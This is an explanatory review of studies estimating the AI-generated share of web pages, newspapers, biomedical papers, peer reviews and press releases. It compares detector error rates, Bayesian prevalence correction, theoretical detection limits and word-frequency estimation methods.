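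Short texts give a detector less evidence. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts that were 256 tokens long and 20% of those that were 128 tokens long. They also cite results from a large benchmark called RAID, where a stricter cutoff reduced the false positive rate from 5% to 1% but raised the share of AI text missed from 20% to 27%.

Language makes a bigger difference. On AI text in languages other than English, Binoculars had a sensitivity of 15% and Open Pangram 36%. Pangram 4 reached 71% on the same texts, so they contained signs of AI that the other two missed. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the test sets covered, and nobody knows how well the detectors work in those languages.

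Detectors have trouble with specialist writing, even in English. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, EditLens caught 24.5% of the AI-written prose in mathematical papers and could not reliably detect AI-written proofs. A proof leaves its author little choice of wording, so there may be little style for a detector to pick up.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which made them more likely to flag writers with smaller vocabularies. Those detectors are now obsolete. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT, when only the "AI" label counts as a positive. Even if the average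 rate is low, it could be higher among a minority of applicants.

Detectors may now be more likely to flag non-native writers' text if a model has corrected the English. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after a model had lightly edited them, it flagged 64%. It flagged 80% of the lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts from the earlier period and 49% from the later one. The paper treats these flags as false positives because people wrote the originals, but many would be correct in a count that includes AI-assisted text.

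Detectors also go out of date. Most of the text in RAID comes from 2023 models, and He and Govindan report that open detectors fail to identify text from the newest models. People can also reword AI text to evade a detector, which can sharply reduce its sensitivity.

### Estimating the errors and the prevalence together

Visokay and colleagues use a Bayesian hierarchical model to estimate the error rates and the prevalence together, rather than putting a single pair of error rates into the formula. The model starts with a plausible range for each unknown and narrows it as data come in. For groups with few pages, it also uses data from similar groups, so a handful of short .edu pages can't produce an extreme estimate. The uncertainty in the final figure includes the uncertainty about the error rates.

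The false positive rates come from 30 snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2021, when almost none of the text was AI-generated. The model estimates a separate rate for each combination of language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links. To check that the flags in this period were mistakes, the researchers ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

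The researchers had to take sensitivity from labelled test sets, because nobody has a list of which recent web pages are AI-generated. Open Pangram's sensitivity on English ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the test set, and they kept that spread in the model as uncertainty. They left out tests that used the same collection of texts as Open Pangram's training. Including those tests would have raised its measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the prevalence estimate by about a fifth.

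The model also allows each detector's error rates to shift once after 2021. For a detector that starts at 72.5% sensitivity, an assumed shift of one standard deviation in either direction gives roughly 67% or 77%. The results depend heavily on this assumption, because a new language model that is harder to detect lowers the number of flags, just as a drop in published AI text would. A single shift is also a crude description of a period in which new language models appeared every few months, though the researchers also tried a version with gradual changes.

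A second detector could help separate the two explanations, which is one reason for including Binoculars. Its false positives were nearly independent of Open Pangram's. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million human pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. However, their misses were correlated, and the model does not account for this, which biases the prevalence estimate downward.

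Binoculars contributed very little, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. On RAID, Binoculars' sensitivity minus its false positive rate would be about 0.7. When the researchers fitted their model to actual web pages, the difference was between −0.06 and 0.04, so Binoculars barely distinguished AI pages from human ones. A detector's sensitivity on a test set can therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity on the web. If Open Pangram has a milder version of the same problem, the true prevalence is higher than the published estimate. The estimate's 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% reflects the model's assumptions as well as the data.

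### Is there a limit to detection?

Better detectors may not make the count reliable if AI writing becomes indistinguishable from human writing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves that no detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. TV is 0 if people and models produce every possible text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. The prevalence correction divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so as TV approaches 0, the divisor does too, and small errors in the rates become large errors in the estimate.

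The bound itself concerns AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a more AI-like score than a random human text. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula comes from plotting the highest possible sensitivity at each false positive rate and taking the area under that curve. The best possible AUROC is 0.995 if TV is 0.9, 0.875 if TV is 0.5, and 0.595 if TV is 0.1.

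AUROC can also help check published error rates. Glickenhaus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9916 for Pangram 4. But a detector that misses 0.34% of AI texts and flags 0.0041% of human texts must have an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the three figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the bound applies to a single sample of text, and that the gap between AI and human text grows as the detector gets more samples from the same source. Suppose a weak test flags 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human sentences. It is nearly useless on one sentence, but with 25 independent sentences, a majority vote catches 85% of AI texts and wrongly flags 15% of human ones. With 101 sentences, it catches 98% and wrongly flags 2%. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where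 TV is the gap for a single sample, so if that gap is half as large, the detector needs about four times as much text.

He and Govindan's results show the same effect on websites. In nine out of ten trials, their classifier missed at most 15.2% of AI-dominant sites when it used one page per site. With 15 pages, that figure fell to 1.5%, and the corresponding false positive rate fell from 0.70% to 0.12%. But real pages from one site are not independent. Some of the remaining errors came from boilerplate, such as footers, that the researchers had failed to remove, and reading more pages with the same footer doesn't correct those errors. More text also doesn't help if human and AI writing are identical, and it isn't available when the item to classify is a 60-word review.

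So far, detection has improved faster than one might expect from the bound. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Since the documents stayed the same, this doesn't prove that each new model's own writing is equally easy to detect. For unedited articles, the low miss rates in Graphite's test on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are better evidence of that.

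### A trend and an accusation

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human text in two successive years, the error adds nearly the same amount to both counts and mostly cancels out of the change between them. The correction can remove what remains. Both remedies apply to counts and can't show whether a particular writer used AI. Bestvater and colleagues warn against treating a detector's result for a single page as conclusive. Their two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but would have agreed on about 90% by chance because people wrote most of the pages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the detectors scored 0.61.

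Two literary prizes faced this problem in 2026. In May, the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* asked Claude only a few months too early, because newer models can match specialised detectors.

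In October, the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story days after giving the award. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the prize had not announced a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

Even a very good detector would wrongly flag some human writing if it checked enough of it. Among 100,000 human-written stories, a 1% false positive rate means 1,000 are wrongly flagged, and a 0.01% rate still means ten. The false positive rate also depends on which results are counted as AI-written. In the study of admissions essays, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. Applicants who submitted several essays had more chances of being wrongly flagged.

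Journalists and readers can also test many stories and publicise only the ones a detector flags, so the public doesn't learn how many were tested. A second detector of a different type would add some evidence, but Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged about three in every thousand human-written web pages. A prize committee would learn more from dated drafts and an interview with the author about how the story developed than from running the same detector again.

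## How much of the web is AI-generated

Five recent studies put the AI-generated share of the web at 10% to 50%. Four used some version of the Pangram detector, and four drew their pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that scans the public web about once a month and publishes each scan. Their estimates differ mainly because they counted different things.

| Study | Sample | Period | Detector | What counts as AI | Result |
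| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues (Pew) | 490,000 English pages, Common Crawl | Jan 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | Score of 0.2 or more | 10% of pages in July 2026; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, Common Crawl | Jan 2019 to Aug 2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Generated or edited text | 23.6% of pages; 32.8% of English-only pages |
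| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, Common Crawl | Jan 2020 to March 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | Mostly AI | 49.9% of new articles in early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages, Internet Archive | Aug 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram 3 | Generated or assisted text | About 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites, Common Crawl | Jan 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars | Most or all prose on the site | 20.9% of sites first archived in early 2026; 7.3% of all sites |

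The measured share of AI-generated pages depends heavily on whether a study counts everything online (the stock) or only what is new (the flow). Bestvater and colleagues found a share of 10% in their full sample, which includes many pages from before ChatGPT, and 35% among newer pages. The 35% figure may not represent all new pages, because it relies on publication dates, which only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry in their code. Those pages are not a random subset, and they probably include more blog posts and news than shop listings.

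Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, but their figure is the share among pages that first appeared in the Internet Archive in a given month of early 2025. The Pew figure is an average over everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026, so the two numbers need not match even if both are right. The term "website" here also refers to only one paragraph of a single page.

Graphite found the highest share even though it counted only articles that are mostly AI-generated. Its sample contains pages with article markup, a publication date and at least 100 words, the kind of page companies publish to attract visitors from search engines. The choice of pages evidently affects these results more than how strictly a study defines an AI-generated page.

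He and Govindan's 20.9% figure comes from 2,839 sites that first appear in their archive sample in the first half of 2026. By the same measure, the share had risen from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025 before falling. They suspect that errors by their detector explain the fall. In September 2026 they built 67 sites with the latest version of Wix's AI website builder, and the detector flagged none of them. It also flagged none of the sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector classified all 1,320 of their test pages correctly, but was too expensive to run on the whole sample. The 20.9% is therefore a lower bound, and the true share may be much higher.

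### A tenth or a third of English pages?

The most puzzling disagreement is between Bestvater and colleagues, who put the AI-generated share of English pages at 10%, and Visokay and colleagues, who put it at 32.8%. They ran the same detector on the same archive a month apart. The gap is too large to be chance, because a random sample of 10,000 pages has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Weighting doesn't explain it either. Visokay and colleagues took extra pages from well-linked sites, but then weighted each group of pages by its size in the crawl, so both results describe the average page.

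Visokay and colleagues' 500-character minimum, about 80 English words, is probably the main reason their estimate differs from Pew's. Only 58% of the pages in the archive reach that length, and the Pew methodology mentions no minimum. Shorter pages, such as login screens and photo galleries, give a detector almost no text to flag. If none of the short pages counted as AI, and the minimum excluded English pages at the same rate as pages overall, 32.8% of the longer pages would be 19% of all pages.

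The studies also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues used Trafilatura, a program that tries to keep a page's main text and drop its menus and footers. Bestvater and colleagues used the text files that Common Crawl supplies with each scan, which leave out code and images. If a 300-word AI article comes with 300 words of menus and legal notices, half of what the detector reads is boilerplate, and the page's score may fall below the cutoff.

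In an appendix, Visokay and colleagues estimate the combined effect of these two choices. Without extracting the main text, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages. They write that this range "brackets" the Pew figure, but the Pew figure is 10%, which is 3 to 9 points lower.

The detector's cutoff may account for some of the rest. The two teams set it differently, and the results on old pages suggest that Visokay and colleagues' cutoff was looser in practice. They flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, or about 2.6% if none of the short pages they excluded would have been flagged. Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1%. The extra false positives add less than two percentage points, but a looser cutoff would also catch more pages that a model had only lightly edited.

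The two studies may also define "English" differently. The 32.8% excludes pages that mix English with another language. Including them would lower it to about 28%, since the bilingual share is 20.2%. But Open Pangram wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the old bilingual pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample as AI-generated. If the Pew sample had included many such pages at a similar cutoff, it would have shown far more than 1% AI text in 2021.

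Only Visokay and colleagues corrected their count for errors, but this changed their English figure very little, so it seems to explain little of the difference between the estimates. They report their model's fitted value of sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each group of pages, and it reaches 0.97 for some English pages. Specificity can't exceed 1, so the fitted sensitivity for those pages must be at least 97%. The shift they estimate after 2021 lowers it to about 93%. At that rate, the detector must have flagged between 31% and 34% of the English-only pages before the correction.

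That fitted sensitivity is surprisingly high, given that Open Pangram caught only 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in their benchmark tests. If it caught the same share on the web, their English figure would be about 42%, while the Pew figure would rise only to about 13%, so correcting both would widen the gap.

The estimates for new pages offer another check, because nearly all AI text must be on pages written or revised after late 2022. If 35% of those pages contain AI text, about 94% of the eligible English pages would have to be that recent for the overall share to reach 32.8%. The Pew figures, after subtracting false alarms, require only about a quarter of pages to be recent. The 94% looks too high and the quarter perhaps too low, though a crawler that favours active sites could push the true share of recent pages well above what most people would guess. The AI share of new pages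 may also have risen well past 35%, at least under the looser cutoff.

Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages could settle the matter. Until then, it is best to quote each figure with its denominator: about a tenth of the English pages that a crawler fetches show signs of AI, as do about a third of those with at least a paragraph of text.

### A plateau and an acceleration

Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has stopped rising. It reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, and has stayed near 50% since the first quarter of 2025. Visokay and colleagues report that the AI share of the whole stock of web content is growing faster than before. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

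A simple relation connects the two. Let turnover be the share of today's pages that are new or rewritten since a year ago. The remaining pages keep last year's AI share, so:

change in stock share = turnover × (AI share of new pages − AI share of stock)

Suppose 25% of web pages are replaced each year, half of all new pages are AI-generated, and no pages are AI-generated at the start. The AI-generated share of all pages rises by 12.5 percentage points in the first year, 9.4 in the second and 7.0 in the third. If turnover and the AI share of new pages stay constant, growth slows because the share among all pages gets closer to the share among new pages each year.

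The next table applies the relation to English-only pages, since Graphite's articles are all in English. The stock shares follow from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates. The 35% is a rough average of Graphite's rising share over the first period.

| | Feb 2023 to Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 to Aug 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in stock share, points a year | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Average AI share of stock | 9% | 24% |
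| AI share of new articles | 35% | 50% |
| Turnover needed per year | 26% | 42% |

The two studies could describe the same pages only if turnover had risen by more than half. If turnover had stayed at 26%, about 66% of new pages since early 2025 would have to be AI-generated, well above Graphite's 50%.

The populations differ because Graphite's filters exclude most product listings, service descriptions and company home pages, which may have adopted AI later than articles did. He and Govindan found many AI-dominant sites belonging to plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, whose pages usually invite the reader to book an appointment. But for late adopters to explain the whole difference, more than 66% of their new pages would have to be AI-generated to make up for articles at 50%, which seems unlikely.

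Rewriting is a more likely explanation for at least part of the difference. When a roofer has a chatbot redo a service page from 2018, the stock of AI pages grows even though nobody has published a new article. In a study by He and Govindan of 34,172 sites with dated pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the later pages had clearly more AI-like scores on 14% of the sites. Shuffling the dates at random produced the same pattern on only about 1%. Sites in their search sample that switched to AI also grew faster. The median number of newly archived addresses rose to 2.3 times its earlier level at these sites and fell to 0.7 times at the others.

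The crawler can also affect turnover in the archive, because each Common Crawl scan is a fresh selection of pages. If the selection shifts towards newer pages, turnover rises even if the web itself has not changed. Visokay and colleagues note that Common Crawl changed its policy during the period to combat link spam.

Some of the acceleration could also be detector error. Growth on bilingual pages rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year, the largest change of any language group. These pages make up a quarter of the total but account for nearly half the overall acceleration, and Open Pangram makes most of its false alarms on them. The acceleration also depends on the assumption that the detectors' false positive rates changed only once after 2021. In a pilot on part of their data, Visokay and colleagues let the rates drift gradually. The model fit about as well, but estimated prevalence declined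 late in the series and ended between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

The Pew data also show the acceleration, which makes it less likely to be a product of the statistical model. Bestvater and colleagues simply counted flagged pages, and the flagged share of .com pages rose from 1.6% in early 2023 to 5.5% in early 2025, then to 9.4% in 2026. The increase per year roughly doubled, from about 1.9 points to 3.9, much as it did in the other team's estimates, though at a lower level. Both teams relied on Open Pangram and Common Crawl, so a change in either would affect both sets of results.

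The evidence for Graphite's plateau also has weaknesses. If its articles since ChatGPT are spread evenly over time, each quarter has about 3,000, which gives a margin of error of nearly two points. That margin could obscure slow growth, but not growth of five points a year. Graphite also did not test its detectors on AI drafts that people had edited. If more writers now edit their AI drafts heavily, the measured share could stay flat while real use grows.

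Both trends could well be real. AI writing may have levelled off among articles while spreading through the rest of the web in new commercial pages and rewritten old ones. Repeating Graphite's count for all types of new page would test this.

### Where the AI text sits

The studies disagree about levels but agree closely about which parts of the web have the most AI text.

| Domain | Flagged by Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Estimated by Visokay and colleagues, Aug 2026 |
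| --- | --- | --- |
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .net | not reported | 20.4% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In both columns, .com has about twice the share of .org, and university and government sites have much lower shares. Part of the difference could come from the kinds of pages each domain hosts. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted every domain type to the same mix of language, length and position in the web's links, .com fell to 26.4% and .gov rose to 7.5%. The adjusted .gov figure is uncertain because government sites have no pages for most of that mix, so the model had to estimate the missing values.

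English-only pages have nearly twice the AI share of pages with no English, 32.8% against 17.0%. In February 2023 the two groups were less than a percentage point apart. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The non-English figure ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% when Visokay and colleagues change their model's settings, while the English figure barely changes. Only one detector scored the non-English pages, and it was tested on text from 2023 models.

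Visokay and colleagues measured a site's position in the web with PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are. The most central tier holds 0.001% of domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The two least connected tiers hold 99% of domains and 70.5% of the eligible pages. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

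These two outer tiers account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, largely because they hold 70.5% of the pages. Prevalence rose faster there, by 24 points, but the 16-point rise in the rest of the web, which is better connected, is also large.

AI text is also about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more (30.2%) as on pages of under 150 words (15.2%). Some of that difference may come from how it was measured, because detectors have more trouble with short texts but the model uses the same detection rate for every length.

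Money is a common motive for running AI-dominant sites. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as a paid service, advertising or affiliate links, on 79.6% of the AI-dominant sites in their archive sample and 59.9% of the others. A few owners can produce a lot of this text. One group of 18 sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, shares a single advertising account and has over 290,000 posts. The group adds only 18 to a count of sites but would dominate most small samples of pages.

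### How much of it readers meet

The share of pages that contain AI text overstates how much of it a typical reader sees if people spend most of their time on well-known sites. PageRank allows a rough adjustment, because it can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each domain. They would spend about 30% of their time in the most central tier, where AI text is rarest, and 21% in the least central, where it is most common. Across all tiers, 16% to 21% of the pages they saw would contain AI text, depending on the exact figures for the middle tiers.

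Many readers find web pages through a search engine rather than at random. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow titles. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to an AI-dominant site, and for 63.5%, at least one of the top twenty did.

Those figures measure the chance that a list of results includes at least one AI-dominant site, which is much higher than the share of results that come from such sites. The AI-dominant sites appeared an average of 6.1 times each, so they made up about 15,000 of the roughly 200,000 results, or 7.5%. The true share could be considerably higher, because He and Govindan could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that turned up. The others did not yield enough suitable pages. Of the classified sites, 13.6% were AI-dominant.

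Bing did not seem to rank AI-dominant sites lower. Their median rank was 12, compared with 11 for other sites. This comparison covers only sites that reached the top twenty, so it doesn't measure how many AI-dominant sites Bing left out altogether.

Graphite, however, cites a separate study of its own to report that mostly AI-generated articles "largely do not appear" in Google or ChatGPT results. It suggests that the plateau occurred because publishers lost interest once they saw that AI articles ranked badly. Graphite did not measure traffic but suspects that AI articles get less of it.

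Graphite is a marketing firm that sells advice on getting found through search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in how well AI articles perform there. It has published its detection results but not the addresses of the articles, so outsiders cannot check them. These facts do not show that its finding is wrong, and the finding can be reconciled with He and Govindan's, because AI articles could be half of what people publish and still a small part of what a search engine shows. The two studies also cover different search engines and count different things, and how-to questions may attract more AI text than most searches.

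None of the five studies covers the places where many people do much of their reading. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login or inside an app, and it misses most of the big social networks. The 500-character minimum excludes most individual posts, comments and reviews, even where a crawler could fetch them. The studies also leave out the answers chatbots write for each user, which become web pages only if somebody publishes them.

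### The forecast of 90% by 2026

For years, news articles and blogs have often repeated a much higher number: experts expected 90% of online content to be AI-generated by 2026. They usually credit Europol, the European Union's police agency. The source is *Facing reality? Law enforcement and the challenge of deepfakes*, a report by Europol's Innovation Lab. An Australian university still listed the report among its references this September (UTS, 2026).

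Harrison's *Experts* quotes the Europol report as saying that "as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetically generated" by 2026. This wording is more cautious than the popular version, because it gives an upper limit on something that might happen. The article's own headline changed "may be" to "will be". The report attributes the estimate to unnamed experts. According to *We're all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight* (Pierznik, 2022), it draws on other books and articles, so the number does not appear to come from any measurement by Europol.

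Europol's definition also covers far more than AI-written text. It includes any media that AI has generated or manipulated, which could arguably include a phone photo sharpened by software. eMarketer's *Navigating the AI content boom* changed the claim again, to 90% of "online information", while noting that the Europol report came out months before ChatGPT use surged.

The forecast was far too high for text. The largest of the five estimates is 50%, and it covers only new articles in English. It is harder to say whether the forecast was also wrong about all media, because none of these studies examined images, audio or video.

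## Estimating AI use in news, science and other public writing

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text came from language models without judging any single document. Models use some words far more often than people do, so those words become more common as the AI share grows. Researchers can estimate that share by comparing the collection with samples of known human and AI writing, or with text people wrote before ChatGPT.

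### The mixture method

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, measured AI use in peer reviews, the reports that experts write on papers submitted to conferences and journals. They took reviews from before ChatGPT as the human reference. For the AI reference, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. They then counted how often each adjective appeared in the two sets, and treated new reviews as a mixture of both:

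word frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the AI share. As an invented example, suppose "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3% of AI sentences and 0.4% of sentences in the new reviews. Then α is (0.4 − 0.1) / (3 − 0.1), or about 10%.

A single word could become fashionable for other reasons, so the researchers used all the adjectives except technical terms. For each sentence, they calculated how probable its combination of adjectives would be in human writing and in AI writing, treating the words as independent. They then used maximum likelihood, choosing the α that made all the sentences together most probable.

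To test the method, the researchers mixed old human reviews with AI reviews in known proportions. The method's estimates of the AI share were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, while the best document-level detector they tried was off by up to 11.2 points. Having ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar barely changed the estimate. But when a model expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full prose, the method counted the result as AI text, even though the opinions were the reviewer's own.

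The AI reference is the weak point, because nobody knows which models and prompts people used. If the reviewers' model put "commendable" in only 1.5% of its sentences, the same data would imply an AI share of 21%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, one of which estimated an AI share of 18% and the other 35%.

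Estimates can also be wrong if the human reference text comes from different kinds of writers than the text being measured. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) sets out a check that compares one pooled reference with separate references for each country and field. It tests both approaches on papers from 2021, when the true AI share was close to zero, so any substantial estimated share must be an error.

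### The excess-vocabulary method

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimate AI use without a reference sample of AI-written text. They adapted their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they projected each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared the projection with actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, so at least that share had probably been written or edited with a language model.

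Counting abstracts that contain any of several words raises this minimum. The share containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points above the projection. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the gap was 13.4 points. The researchers averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

The true share could be much higher, because the method doesn't count AI text that contains none of the chosen words. In one test in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a GPT model used its most frequent marker, a Korean word for "in particular", in only 47% of the abstracts it processed. Even if that model had processed every abstract in Korea, the minimum estimated from that word alone would be at most 47%. In real abstracts from 2026, the best single word gave a minimum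 of 16.1%, and a set of 47 words gave 33.0%.

Holzwarth and colleagues go further and turn the minimum into an estimate. They start from the mixture equation, but instead of measuring how often AI texts contain a word, they use the fact that this can't exceed 100%. That gives:

AI share ≥ (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (1 − expected frequency)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. At least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts were therefore AI-assisted. With a large enough set of words, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one of them, so the minimum should be close to the true share.

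This method gives an AI share of 89% for December 2025 when applied to the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. But one edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count toward that share. Using a random 255-word passage from each paper instead lowered the estimate to 40%. For passages of that length, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

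The estimate for whole papers is also sensitive to the projection. In a related calculation for all of 2025, about 95% of papers contained at least one marker word, and the estimated AI share was 68%. Those figures imply that without AI, about 16% of papers would have had no marker words, compared with the actual 5%. If people had picked up enough of the words to lower that 16% to 10%, the estimated AI share would be 50%.

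The researchers' simulation recovered the true AI share to within two points, but it didn't test this risk because it treated human word use as known. The researchers also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used AI for writing assistance. That makes a high figure for papers plausible, especially since most papers have several authors, any of whom could have used a model.

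### When people and models change their words

People may learn words from AI text and use them in their own writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yakura and colleagues that found AI-favoured words becoming more common in unscripted academic speech on podcasts after ChatGPT's release. A scientist who has picked up "delve" from colleagues would add to the excess of such words even if she writes every word herself. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct AI use, but they cannot separate the two. The problem grows each year as the last pre-ChatGPT data get older.

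Some writers avoid words associated with AI. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Geng and Trotta showing that several well-known marker words dropped sharply in early 2024, after people learned to associate them with AI. In their own study of 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, Kosch and colleagues found that marker words peaked around 2024 and then faded. The papers' prose had started becoming denser before ChatGPT was available, so some of the later change might have happened anyway.

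Newer models also use different words. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) report in *Beyond Via* that newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Some now tend to use "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and both words rose clearly above their earlier trends only in 2025. An estimate based on a word list from 2023 could therefore fall while AI use was rising.

The mixture method has the same problem when its AI reference gets old. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), for example, reuses word probabilities from an earlier study of biology preprints. This saves work but ties the results to the models and prompts used in that study. Researchers could generate new reference texts every year and apply both the old and new references to the same papers to see how much of a trend comes from changing the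 reference.

Applying the mixture method to a single document makes all these errors harder to average out. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) calculates a score for each abstract this way. An abstract has only a few sentences, so an author's habit of using "crucial" could noticeably raise its score.

### Estimates for different kinds of writing

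The most detailed figures for news come from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the Pangram detector on each article rather than estimating a share from word frequencies. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers business and official writing, using the mixture method. The table gives the latest figure from each study.

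| Writing | Full sample | Date of estimate | Estimated AI share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US newspapers | 186,507 articles | Summer 2025 | 9.1% of articles | Russell and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers | 1.19 million papers | Dec 2025 | 89% of papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Peer reviews for ICLR | 27,992 reviews | 2024 conference | 10.6% of sentences | Liang and colleagues, 2024 |
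| Press releases on Newswire | 537,413 releases on three services | Sept 2024 | 23.8% of text | Liang and colleagues, 2025 |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 releases | Mid-2024 | 13.7% of text | Liang and colleagues, 2025 |
| US consumer complaints about finance | 687,241 complaints | Aug 2024 | 17.7% of text | Liang and colleagues, 2025 |
| LinkedIn job postings | 304.3 million postings | Oct 2023 | 3% to 4% | Liang and colleagues, 2025 |

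The rows differ in units and dates, so they don't form a ranking. Biomedical papers would look much closer to press releases if the table gave the 40% figure for short passages. The newspaper figure is the share of articles that Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated (5.2%) or as a mixture of human and AI writing (4.0%).

AI use is more common at smaller newspapers. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% at larger ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 0.7% of news articles and 4.5% of opinion pieces, many of them by prominent guest writers. False alarms can therefore account for at most 0.7% of the news articles it checked from those three papers. At least one author is affiliated with Pangram Labs, the detector's vendor, so the study is not fully independent.

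Russell and colleagues also checked accuracy, which affects the harm per page. They found made-up claims in 41% of the AI-generated articles they checked, and such claims were about eight times as common as in human-written news. Weaker editing at the outlets that use AI most could explain some of that gap. Only seven of 200 flagged articles disclosed the use of AI, so readers had little warning.

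The peer-review figures are now mainly of historical interest. The estimated AI share of ICLR conference reviews rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% in 2024. EMNLP, a language-technology conference, had the highest share in 2023, at 16.9%, while journals in the *Nature* group showed no significant rise. Reviews submitted within three days of the deadline tended to have a higher AI share.

AI use in press releases seemed to level off early. Newswire's estimated AI share was 24.3% in December 2023 and 23.8% in September 2024. The researchers suggest that adoption may have reached a natural limit or that newer models had become harder to recognise. The estimated share in biomedical papers rose from 52% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, so press releases may not have stayed at 24%.

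The closest of these figures to an estimate for social platforms is for LinkedIn job postings, which reached 10% to 15% in some job categories at small firms founded after 2015, but job postings are a poor guide to ordinary posts and comments. In principle, the mixture method would suit social media well, since it can pool millions of posts that are too short for a detector to classify individually. It would need human and AI reference posts with the same slang, topics and mix of languages as the platform.

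### Splitting the total between providers

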